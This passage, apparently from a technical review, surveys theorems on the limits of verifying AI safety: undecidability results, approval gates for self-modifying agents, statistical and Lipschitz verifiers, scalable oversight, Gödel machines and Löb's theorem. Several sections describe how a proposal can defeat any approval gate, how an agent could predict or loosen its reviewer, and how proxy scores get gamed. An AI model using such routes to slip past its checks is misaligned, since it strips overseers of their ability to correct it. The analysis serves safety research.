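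The person's proof assumes that *A* is accurate. Somebody who doubts *A* cannot complete the proof, and somebody who trusts an inaccurate *A* may "prove" that the program stops when it actually loops. The theorem is therefore about what a person can prove by trusting *A*, whether or not that trust is justified.

The three-step version fails if *A* might run forever, because the program might then never get past step 1. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this by having the program read a finished record of a run of *A* instead of running *A*. The program's input is the code of some program *P* and a supposed record of *A* judging *P*. If the record is genuine and ends in "well-behaved", the program runs *P* on that same input and puts the word "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it returns 0. Suppose there were a genuine record of *A* judging this program well-behaved. Given its own code and that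 record, the program would have to return "Not" followed by its own output. No finite output can equal "Not" followed by itself, so the program would run forever and *A* would have been wrong.

The construction works for any system that is a program, including language models and systems that answer partly at random. It also works for harmful behaviour, as long as *A* always finishes and does nothing harmful while it runs. A program can run *A* on itself and do harm only if *A* classes it as harmless.

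Retraining does not remove the problem. Developers could train a successor, *A*′, to solve the program built around *A*, but the same construction then produces a program built around *A*′.

The importance of this result depends on the third definition, under which a system fails if it misses a single problem that a person can solve. The definitions of AGI that researchers use in practice are much less demanding. A system could earn full marks on all ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery and still abstain on the self-referring program. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest, more speculatively, that once systems are general, it may not be far-fetched for a program to call the system that is judging it. For example, a coding agent might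 well have to review software that uses the same agent.

### Systems that are right about the odds

Never being wrong is a strict standard, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider calibrated systems. The programs may use random numbers, so the same program can halt on some runs and not on others. If a calibrated system answers "halts" for a program with a probability *p* greater than zero, the program's real chance of halting must be within 0.25 of *p*. This is lenient, since a system that answers "halts" 60% of the time passes if the real chance is anywhere from 35% to 85%.

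The new program runs the system on the program's own code many times to estimate whether *p* is above or below one half. It loops forever if *p* seems to be above one half and stops if *p* seems to be below. The estimate is right at least 99% of the time. If *p* is 0.6, the program therefore halts at most 1% of the time, far below 35%. If *p* is 0.4, it halts at least 99% of the time, far above the permitted 65%. If *p* is exactly one half, the estimation rarely ends, and the program halts at most 10% of the time.

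Only a system that never answers "halts" avoids this problem, and the program then halts at least 99% of the time. The paper concludes that a calibrated system must always abstain here, but its definition also allows the answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, even though that answer is almost always wrong.

### The comparison with Lucas and Penrose

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that such a statement is true, and so have mathematical insight that no machine can have. A central objection, which goes back to Turing, is that a person can see that the statement is true only by assuming that the reasoning behind it is sound, and people cannot be certain of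 that about their own reasoning.

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem covers only accurate systems that somebody trusts, and they state the assumption of accuracy openly. They do not claim that people can out-reason every machine, and they deny that human reasoning is superior overall, citing the long record of research on human error.

People have blind spots of the same kind. The sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence" is false if Alice asserts it and true if she never does. In the second case, Bob can say that it is true. His only advantage is that the sentence is not about him. Likewise, a second AI system that assumed *A*'s accuracy could solve the program built around *A*, though it would fail on one built around itself.

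### Finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and fast enough to be usable. The argument for unlimited inputs relies on Rice's theorem and on Gödel's, since a system may be safe even if the chosen axioms cannot prove it.

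Real computers, however, have limited memory and therefore a limited number of possible states, which someone could in principle examine in full. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that this works for any one fixed, finite system. It cannot provide a guarantee covering every possible finite configuration, because of a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's proof again starts from the halting problem. A complete run of a program *M* fits in a table, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. A logical formula can describe a table in which the top row contains the input, each later row follows from the one above by *M*'s rules, and some row shows that *M* has stopped. A finite table fits this description if and only if *M* halts, so the claim "no finite table fits this description" is true exactly when *M* runs forever.

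No procedure can eventually confirm every claim that is true of all finite tables. If one could, running it alongside *M* would solve the halting problem, because eventually either *M* would stop or the procedure would confirm that *M* never stops. For safety, this means that a search through larger and larger configurations will eventually find a violation if there is one, but no method can always confirm that there is none.

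An operator who runs one system on known hardware doesn't need a guarantee for every conceivable machine, but examining even one finite system can take far too long. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, and a computer that examined a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that runs *A* to find out whether the program itself will stop within a trillion steps. If *A* answers that it won't, the program stops immediately. Otherwise, it loops forever. Unless *A* takes nearly a trillion steps to answer, it must say "don't know", but someone who trusts *A* can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop in time.

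Gumbau Mezquita uses complexity theory to describe how hard checking is. In the worst case, checking a fixed finite system is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Polynomial here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Gumbau Mezquita infers that if P and PSPACE differ, some specifications have no checking procedure faster than exponential. That is too strong, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and many rates of growth lie between polynomial and exponential.

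The paper concludes that no general checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Ordinary testing is not sound, exhaustive search is not tractable, and a cautious filter that blocks some harmless actions is not complete. For an especially dangerous system, that incompleteness may be quite acceptable.

### Building only systems that halt

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but emphasise that it concerns arbitrary programs. Developers can instead start with components that provably have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which gives an unlimited supply of systems with that property. The paper proposes that halting should be one such property.

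A standard neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, for each answer. If its input has *L* bits, a checker could in principle try all 2^*L* inputs, but this quickly becomes impractical as *L* grows. An input of 100 bits is about 12 characters of text, and checking every such input at a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years.

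Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a separate program, the judge, that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system meets the judge's standard on every input, whatever the network has learned. The hard part is writing a judge whose standard matches what people want.

Agents complicate the proposal because an agent runs a model repeatedly, and this loop may never end even though each step does. Melo and colleagues propose adding either a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, or a penalty that rises over time until continuing is no longer worthwhile.

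They also say that guaranteed halting makes a system's other behavioural properties decidable. This is true only if input length is limited. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs *M* in isolation for *n* steps, and deletes the user's files if *M* has finished by then. It always halts, but it is safe for every *n* only if *M* never finishes, so a procedure that could judge all such programs would solve the halting problem. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) has a similar result for programs that fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop begins. These programs always halt, but no procedure can decide for all of them whether a program gives the same output on every input.

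Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, worked out exactly which properties remain decidable for classes of programs like these. Reading the code helps very little. If a general procedure can establish a property from the code, another can establish it by running the program on finitely many inputs, given an upper limit on the size of the shortest program in the class with the same behaviour. No finite number of runs can generally confirm that a program behaves well on infinitely many inputs.

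The claim by Melo and colleagues holds for a system that accepts a limited amount of text and takes a limited number of steps. Language models already have the first limit, and a counter can impose the second on an agent. Gumbau Mezquita replies that such limits make only one fixed structure decidable, that deciding it may take a prohibitive amount of computation, and that an AGI needs a guarantee for whatever configuration its self-modification produces next. For a system that does not change, only the objection about computation applies, and the filter largely avoids it by judging one output at a time. Melo and colleagues stress that halting does not make a system aligned with human values. Their method of altering outputs could equally produce a provably misaligned system.

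### Whether generality makes the difference

Gumbau Mezquita attributes the difficulty to generality. On this account, a narrow AI works within a logic weak enough for an algorithm to decide every question in it, while an AGI must be able to carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

Rice's theorem does not distinguish general systems from ordinary software. It covers every program in an ordinary language such as Python, including tax calculators and programs that sort lists. Some of these programs can still be proved correct. The proof for a sorting program that inserts numbers one at a time takes a few lines, and engineers have proved much larger programs correct. A question can be undecidable only over an infinite collection of cases. For a single program the answer is either yes or no, though we may lack a proof of it.

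A single program can raise an undecidable question if it runs any code a user supplies. No procedure can tell, for every possible web page, whether a browser will finish running the page's code. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, similarly argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. But a browser is a narrow product. Its designers can also deny page code any means of opening the user's files without predicting what the code will compute.

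*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) represents an agent's life as an alternating series of perceptions and actions and sorts all possible series into Good and Bad. It follows from Rice's theorem that no general automated procedure can tell whether an agent will always stay within the Good ones. Jilk notes that people may still be able to prove this for a particular agent. The proof is trivial for an agent that never acts, and chip designers do something comparable for microprocessors, with great effort.

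General systems are harder to verify for practical reasons, none of which shows that a proof is impossible. According to Jilk, developers would need a new proof after every change to the code, and the proof for a learning agent would have to cover every possible history of its perceptions. Developers of general systems also lack the stable specification that chip designers have because people have built microprocessors before. The author of a sorting program can choose a structure that makes the proof easy, whereas training sets billions of weights for performance.

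### Checking the checker

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, made a broader and less formal argument a decade before Gumbau Mezquita, who credits him with the term "unverifiability". He argues that a proof deserves only as much confidence as the person or program that checked it, and that each checker must be checked in turn. The chain usually ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that mathematical proofs, software and AI systems can be shown to be correct with increasing probability, but never with certainty.

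The argument has some support from experience. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and estimates of software bugs that range from 2.3 to 50 per thousand lines of code.

But the regress applies equally to the proof that a sorting program sorts, so it gives no special reason to doubt AGI. It also doesn't show that the remaining doubt is large. If two checkers each miss one error in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one error in a million. Yampolskiy accepts that further checking can provide as much assurance as people will pay for, and notes that the argument itself is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

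Yampolskiy also proposes that capability and control trade off, so that a more intelligent system is less likely to be predictable or verifiable. He supports this with an analogy to trade-offs in physics and logic, such as the one between position and momentum, rather than a proof.

### Intentions, actions and consequences

Even a perfect proof covers only the properties in its specification. Jilk distinguishes between an agent's intentions, its actions and the consequences of those actions, and argues that safety proofs often establish something about intentions, while people care about consequences.

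Suppose, as an extreme example, that an agent contains a small component that only outputs "Good" or "Bad" to indicate what kind of action the agent intends. The developers build it to always output "Good", and prove that it does. They have proved that the agent always reports good intentions, but the rest of the agent determines what it does. Jilk finds a milder form of the same fault in layered designs, where developers verify a logical decision-making layer and leave perception and movement to other software. A rule such as "never kill a human" may hold within the logic while the other software mistakes a person for an object.

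Developers could instead add a filter that checks each action just before the agent performs it. Jilk calls this a "deontological governor" and thinks it would be fairly easy to build and verify if a computer could apply the rules. Developers would not have to verify it again whenever the agent learned something, as they would with a proof about the whole agent. But someone would still have to work out which actions lead to acceptable results. For an agent in the physical world, that requires predicting how people will respond and what physical events will follow, many of which are chaotic, and no existing model of the world is good enough to do this.

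This difficulty does separate general systems from narrow ones, because a general agent might act anywhere. By contrast, the specification of a sorting program refers only to its input and output lists, and a machine in a closed, regulated setting needs only a small model of its surroundings.

Jilk concludes that people should stop using words such as "guarantee" and "prove" about the safety of AGI. That is right for the consequences of an AGI's actions but too sweeping for the actions themselves. A verified filter that stops an agent from sending anything outside a company's network provides a real guarantee, even though nobody can foresee what the company's staff will do after reading the agent's internal messages.

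## Theorems on approving each self-modification

A verified filter on an agent's actions provides a guarantee only while the agent cannot rewrite the filter. If an agent can change its own code, something has to decide which changes take effect. In an automated system, that is an approval gate, such as a set of tests, an AI reviewer, or a reward model (a model trained to score outputs). The gate receives the current system *p* and a proposed successor *q*, and it must eventually answer yes or no. It is sound if it approves only real improvements and complete if it approves all of them.

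### A candidate that defeats any gate

Moser and colleagues proved that no automated gate can be both sound and complete for every possible proposal. Their proof scores a program's quality as 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and as 0 otherwise. The current program *p* outputs 0, so any program that scores 1 improves on it.

Suppose someone has built a gate, *V*. The proposed successor *q* has three steps:

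1. Run *V* on *p* and on *q*'s own code.
2. If *V* approves *q*, output 0.
3. If *V* rejects *q*, output 1.

If *V* approves *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no improvement, so *V* is not sound. If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so *V* is not complete. *V* always finishes, so one of these must happen. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own code in this way, so *q* exists.

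The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program does, such as average reward or success rate on a benchmark, as long as two behaviours score differently. The program *q* produces the lower-scoring behaviour on approval and the higher-scoring one on rejection.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate, *q*, that uses the gate as a component. Similarly, an agent that had learned to predict its reviewer could write changes to suit that reviewer. A cautious developer would lose little by rejecting *q*, a strange program with no practical use. The theorem is more important as a warning not to expect any gate to be perfect when the proposer can predict its decisions.

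Making the gate less predictable does not restore the guarantee. If a gate flips coins and errs at most a third of the time on any proposal, a computer can work through every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer. The result would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Keeping the gate's code secret stops the proposer from writing *q*, but *q* still exists, and the proposer may learn to predict the gate from its past answers. The theorem applies only to procedures a computer can carry out alone, so it does not cover a gate that consults a person, but it gives no reason to think the person would judge better.

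An easier task is to return one real improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains any. Moser and colleagues proved that no program can always do this either, even if it can read the code that generates the list. In their counterexample, the list starts with a new *q*, and every other entry is a copy of *p*. This *q* runs the search program on the list, outputs 0 if the search picks *q*, and outputs 1 otherwise. The search therefore either picks a program that is no improvement or misses the only improvement on the list.

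### What time limits recover

Real gates stop each test after a set time. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps. A gate can test a fixed number of proposals, running each for *T* steps, and return the first that beats the current program. If it also limits the time for generating each proposal, it always finishes. Any program it returns beats the current one on the timed score, and it finds an improvement if any proposal it tests is one.

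The self-referring candidate scores 0 here because it runs out of time. It has to run the gate, which takes more than *T* steps in total because it runs other programs for up to *T* steps each. Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that act in an environment with finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, and known probabilities. They also wrote their main theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof.

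The recovered guarantee applies only to the timed score, which is a proxy for true quality. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates, each of which raises the proxy score but lowers true quality. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but takes slightly too long on all of them. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but breaks its solution to another.

| Updates accepted | Correct within the time limit (proxy score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | All correct answers (true score) |
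|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With 2*k* tasks, the proxy score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. The gate applies the proxy correctly, and nobody is trying to deceive it. A user who needs quick answers might prefer the last version, but a user who can wait gets half as many correct answers as before. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Nobody yet knows how fast such losses can build up if the agent adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

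### Validation gains and growing capacity

A proxy score can also mislead through luck. Suppose an agent guesses the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and tries 1,000 edits that only change its guesses. Every version has a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest will probably score about 66%. Developers normally guard against this with validation data, which the model did not train on, but an agent that tries enough versions can get lucky on it too.

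The risk grows with the range of patterns that the agent's models can express. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures this range by capacity, the largest number of examples on which a family of models can reproduce every possible set of yes-or-no labels. In one example, a program sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can match any labels on two numbers, and one of degree 9 can match any labels on ten, even labels chosen by coin flips. A perfect score on ten numbers is then no evidence that the program will classify an eleventh correctly. An agent that keeps raising the degree because its score improves may learn nothing about the real pattern.

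Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying agent can still learn reliably from some finite number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if all the models it could reach have limited capacity when taken together. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a version that can express only one rule has no capacity by this measure, but a long series of such versions could include every possible rule.

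They propose a gate with two requirements. The successor must belong to a family of models that the developers chose before seeing the validation data, with a capacity of at most *K*. Its validation error must also satisfy

new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is a margin for chance, large enough that the measured and true errors of every model in the family probably differ by no more than ε. The new model may look better than it is by up to ε, and the old one worse by up to ε, so the gate subtracts 2ε from the measured improvement. With high probability, every accepted change is therefore a true improvement of at least τ, even if the gate reuses the same validation data each time.

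The margin ε is roughly the square root of the ratio of the capacity *K* to the number of validation examples. Ignoring a constant factor, a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples give an ε of about 0.1, so the gate would require an improvement of more than twice that, or 20 percentage points. Zhang and Li's experimental gate accepted a gain of 0.10 points on 500 problems. For a model with billions of weights, the capacity is so large that the rule would approve almost nothing.

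Wang and colleagues accept that large neural networks often do much better on new data than such worst-case bounds predict. They worry that no general guarantee covers an agent that keeps enlarging what it can express. Their proof that an agent exceeds every limit assumes that it gets a bonus for added capacity, so they do not show that every self-modifying agent will do this. The guarantee also assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

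The guarantee also lapses if the agent can loosen the gate. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that such a gate is one more thing for the agent to optimize, so something outside the agent's reach has to enforce it. They also worry that an agent could keep its visible skills while becoming harder to correct. In a small experiment, they trained one classifier up to a set limit and another well past it. The classifiers' accuracy hardly differed, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test and training error, measured by a standard loss function, rose from 0.030 to 0.058. This is weak evidence, because the reported spread in each figure was larger than the difference between them.

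### A budget for harmful changes

A gate that sometimes makes mistakes might still be acceptable if it lets through few enough harmful changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) sets two conditions for a system that modifies itself forever. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the change at step *n* if it is harmful, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. The sum of all the δₙ must be finite, and the sum of all the TPRₙ must be infinite. The expected number of accepted harmful changes then stays finite, while the system continues to accept safe ones indefinitely.

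A constant δ of one in a million fails the first condition, because the risks eventually add up to more than any limit. The gate has to become stricter over time. If δₙ is 1/*n*², for example, the total risk never exceeds about 1.64.

Stricter gates also reject more safe changes. Scrivens considers gates that classify a change by measurable features, where a safe change and a harmful one can look alike. For such a gate,

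TPR ≤ *C* × δ^β

*C* and β, which is between 0 and 1, depend on how much safe and harmful changes overlap. To derive the bound, Scrivens considers the set of feature values that the gate accepts, which a harmful change falls in with probability δ. Weighting each point in the set by how much more likely it is for a safe change than for a harmful one turns δ into TPR. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, then separates the weights, which give *C*, from the size of the set, which gives δ^β.

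Suppose the features reduce to one number that follows a bell curve for each kind of change, with the two averages one standard deviation apart. The bound then holds with β = 2/3 and *C* ≈ 2.72. If δₙ is 1/*n*², TPRₙ can be at most 2.72/*n*^(4/3). These limits add up to less than 10, so the gate would accept fewer than ten proposals on average, even if every proposal were safe and the system ran forever.

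The two conditions therefore conflict for any gate of this kind whose δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p*, for some *p* greater than 1. But if the risks fall more slowly and still have a finite sum, as with 1/(*n* × (ln *n*)²), the best possible classifier may meet both conditions.

Scrivens also calculates the most that any such gate can achieve in a fixed number of steps, which avoids the question of what happens over infinite time. For a million steps, a total risk budget of 1 and the same two bell curves, the best policy is to divide the budget equally, so δ is one in a million at each step. Only one harmful change in a million scores more than 4.75 standard deviations above the harmful average, so the threshold is set there. This is 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average, and a safe change exceeds it with a probability of about 0.000087. Over a million steps, the gate accepts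 about 87 safe changes if every proposal is safe, or one harmful change on average if every proposal is harmful.

Running for longer helps very little, raising the total from about 33 in 10,000 steps to 87 in a million. The budget is also fairly lenient, since it would allow a 63% chance of accepting at least one harmful change if every proposal were harmful. A separation of one standard deviation is generous too. Scrivens reports 0.06 to 0.09 in three control systems, and at those values the gate would accept fewer than two safe changes in a million steps.

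### Staying close to a known safe point

Scrivens's way out is a sound verifier that approves only changes close to a system already known to be safe. Suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least 0.5 metres from every obstacle on a list of test routes. Call this margin *m*. Suppose also that changing the controller's parameters by a distance of 1 can move the robot's path by at most 10 metres. This figure is the Lipschitz constant, *L*. The verifier then accepts any change smaller than

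*r* = *m*/*L* = 0.5/10 = 0.05

A change of that size moves the path by less than 0.5 metres, so the robot cannot hit anything on those routes. Checking a proposal requires only measuring its distance from the original parameters. A verifier that accepts half of all safe proposals would accept 500,000 in a million steps, compared with 87 for the classifier.

Scrivens presents this as a fundamental difference between classification and verification, but the verifier is also a yes-or-no rule based on a measurable feature, distance. It escapes the bound because there are no harmful changes within its distance threshold, whereas the bound assumes that harmful changes can appear wherever safe ones do. The advantage comes from knowing where a region without harmful changes lies, which the proof shows. A classifier that used the same distance threshold would do equally well.

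Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changing only 147,456 parameters added to the model. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the accepted region were safe, and the estimated true positive rate was 0.352.

This evidence is limited because a model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice, and 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. Scrivens also estimated *L* from 100 random directions and multiplied the estimate by five for safety, so the guarantee holds only if the real value is no higher than the result. With the estimated *L*, the formula gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53 in the experiment. Of 100 changes outside the cap, eight were unsafe, all at more than 1.5 times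 the capped radius. If any of these eight lay within 97, the estimate of *L* was too low and the uncapped verifier would have accepted a harmful change.

The bounds that Scrivens derived mathematically are stricter, allowing about three training steps in GPT-2 and about two in a network with the dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 500,000 accepted changes in the earlier comparison could all lie close to the starting point, so the final system might barely differ from the original. To move further, someone has to establish a new safe point and measure its margin. Scrivens also counts any safe change as useful, even if it does nothing for the system's abilities.

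In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens reports that verifiers with proven values of *L* accepted no harmful modifications in networks of up to 17,408 parameters. Checking groups of parameters separately allowed changes up to 37 times larger than applying a single limit to the whole network.

### Whether safety survives the next change

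Gumbau Mezquita asks whether anyone can tell in advance that a safe system will still be safe after its next change. The paper represents self-modification as a fixed update rule that turns any program into its successor. For some rules, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the successor will have the same safety status as the original. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same safety status after the change" instead of "is safe". It assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe.

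Gumbau Mezquita concludes that the problem remains even when people know that the current system is safe. This doesn't follow for every such rule, as one of the paper's own examples shows. There, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update rule makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "safety will be lost" is right about every safe program. The undecidable part is whether a program was safe to begin with.

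The conclusion does hold for other rules. Suppose the current program harmlessly prints the code of some program *M*, and the rule produces a successor that runs *M* in isolation and then deletes the user's files. The successor deletes the files only if *M* halts, so predicting whether it will do so for every *M* would solve the halting problem, as in the proof of Rice's theorem.

According to Gumbau Mezquita, people can therefore certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which would make it narrow. But if the update rule can never alter a verified filter or give the agent a way around it, the filter's guarantee survives any number of changes while the rest of the system keeps learning. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rule in this way avoids the theorem but reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement, and adds that the theorem does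 not show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

Gumbau Mezquita identifies two further problems with checking each new version. First, a system that starts running its new code before the check is complete will act for a while without approval. Developers can avoid this by pausing the system during the check, though long checks would make it less useful. Second, every version in a series can pass its tests and still be faulty. If the tests at stage *t* use the inputs from 0 to *t*, version *t* could answer exactly those inputs correctly and fail on all later ones. The argument does not show how likely a real system is to develop this way.

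### AI systems that supervise AI systems

Developers might have another AI system do the checking. Research on scalable oversight studies ways for people or weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. In one proposal, called debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the right answer.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that such supervision faces a dilemma. A supervisor weaker than the system can inspect only part of its behaviour, so it could miss a harmful change. A supervisor that can represent everything the system might do is itself an AGI, and if it also modifies itself, no algorithm can guarantee that it will remain a good supervisor. A second supervisor could watch the first, but the top one would always be unsupervised.

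Much of this depends on assuming that the supervisors modify themselves. Developers can instead keep a supervisor fixed while the system below it changes. They would still have to establish that the supervisor is reliable, but not again each time the system changes.

A checker can also be much simpler than the system it checks if the system has to supply the evidence. A proof checker, for example, can verify proofs it could never find. Such a checker doesn't need to predict the system's behaviour on every input, because it only has to confirm each step of an argument. The dilemma is more serious for tasks without this kind of evidence, such as judging whether a change has made an agent's advice wiser.

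### Gates that refuse some good changes

The theorem of Moser and colleagues rules out only gates that are both sound and complete, so a sound gate that rejects some good changes is still possible. In one design, every proposal must come with a proof that the successor is better, and a fixed program checks the proof. If the proof system is sound, the gate never approves a change that fails to improve the specified score.

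Such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. A computer could go through all possible proofs in order of length and eventually list every change the gate would approve, but no computer can list every real improvement in this way. Under the simple score used in the theorem, showing that *q* improves on *p* includes showing that *p* does not output 1, which may be because *p* runs forever. A complete list of improvements would give a way to confirm that any given program never outputs 1, and no such method exists. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, programmers could complete the list by adding them by hand.

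A gate that misses infinitely many improvements can still approve infinitely many others, just as the list of even numbers is infinite though it omits every odd number. The number of useful changes the gate approves depends on how many the system can prove to be improvements, and each proof has to cover a successor that may reason in ways the current system does not.

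## Systems that must prove their own rewrites are safe

A system can also contain its own approval gate. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that approves rewrites, once it has proved that the change is useful. Moser and colleagues would classify this as a proof-carrying gate, so it must miss some real improvements. A program that acts only on proof also has trouble approving a successor that does the same, because it cannot prove that its own kind of proof is reliable.

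### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that share the computer's time. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other searches for proofs. A utility function defines the goal, such as the total expected reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. They cover:

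- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware;
- the machine's initial software, including the proof searcher itself;
- what the designers know about how the environment responds to the machine;
- the reward for each event and the cost of each action, including computation;
- the utility function;
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

The second item isn't circular, because a program can contain a complete description of its own code. A rewrite then takes four steps:

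1. The searcher writes a candidate program into a reserved part of memory and builds a proof about it. Only a few fixed instructions can add a line to the proof, and each new line must be an axiom, a fact read from the machine's own memory, or a consequence of earlier lines.
2. The machine checks whether the last line is the "target theorem", which states that switching to the candidate at a certain time *t* gives higher utility than leaving the code alone.
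3. It checks that *t* has not already passed.
4. At time *t* it hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

The proof does not have to establish the exact utility of either option. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the brief effort of installing the change.

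A machine that keeps its current code goes on searching, so the target theorem also compares the candidate with whatever the search might find later. If waiting would probably lead to something much better, the theorem is false. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that switching now is better than waiting, as measured by the machine's own utility function. The candidate need not be the best possible program. A change that allowed ruinous later changes would have low utility, so he argues that one proof covers all the later rewrites too.

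Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. For the machine's conclusions to be reliable in general, the axioms must also be true, and consistent axioms can be false. For example, adding the false axiom "arithmetic contains a contradiction" to ordinary arithmetic gives a consistent system.

### Why nobody has run one at a useful scale

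The first obstacle is the time needed to search for a proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries every program that might generate one and gives shorter programs more time. With ten instructions to choose from, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one step in 10²⁰. On a computer that executes a billion steps per second, that program would advance one step about every 3,000 years. The method is optimal only in a sense that ignores constant factors, however large. The machine could replace this searcher with a faster one, but the original searcher would first have to find a proof that the replacement was worthwhile.

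Language models have made finding proofs much faster. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in language models and verification makes self-modifying programs worth revisiting, and proposes that every modification carry a proof. The proofs would establish stated properties of the system, a more modest goal than proving that a change raises utility over the system's lifetime.

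Better proof search does not supply the axioms a machine needs about its environment. A machine that plays chess can have exact axioms, but one that runs a business would need axioms about customers and suppliers. Very cautious axioms might allow almost any behaviour from the environment, so that hardly any rewrite would be provably useful, while detailed axioms would probably contain mistakes. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a real machine gains nothing from an improvement it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory, and that in some environments it could never prove any rewrite useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 tests its rewrites instead of proving them useful.

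### Löb's theorem

A more basic obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a system strong enough for arithmetic whose axioms a computer can list. Then *T* can prove "if *T* proves *A*, then *A* is true" only for statements *A* that it can already prove.

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "if *T* proves *L*, then *A* is true".

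1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. *T* can then also prove that it has proved *L*, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. From these two facts *T* can derive *A*. Therefore, if *T* proves *L*, it proves *A*, and *T* can follow this reasoning itself.
2. Suppose *T* also accepts that if it proves *A*, then *A* is true. *T* can now conclude that if it proves *L*, then *A* is true.
3. That conclusion is *L*, so *T* has proved *L*. By the first step, it also proves *A*.

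The argument works for any *A*. If *T* accepted that all its proofs were reliable, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

### Two agents and a water tank

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this theorem to self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A design "tiles" if each version is willing to produce another version with the same important properties, the way identical tiles repeat across a floor.

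Suppose agent A controls a tank's inlet valve, which has settings from 0 to 9. At setting 9, water enters faster than it can drain, so the tank eventually overflows. A may choose a setting only if it has a proof in *T* that the tank will never overflow at that setting. A is considering replacing itself with agent B, which follows the same rule and uses the same *T* but finds proofs faster. A may install B only if it has a proof in *T* that B will never cause an overflow.

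A person would approve B by arguing as follows:

1. B chooses a setting only after finding a proof in *T* that the setting is safe.
2. If *T* proves that a setting is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, B chooses only safe settings.

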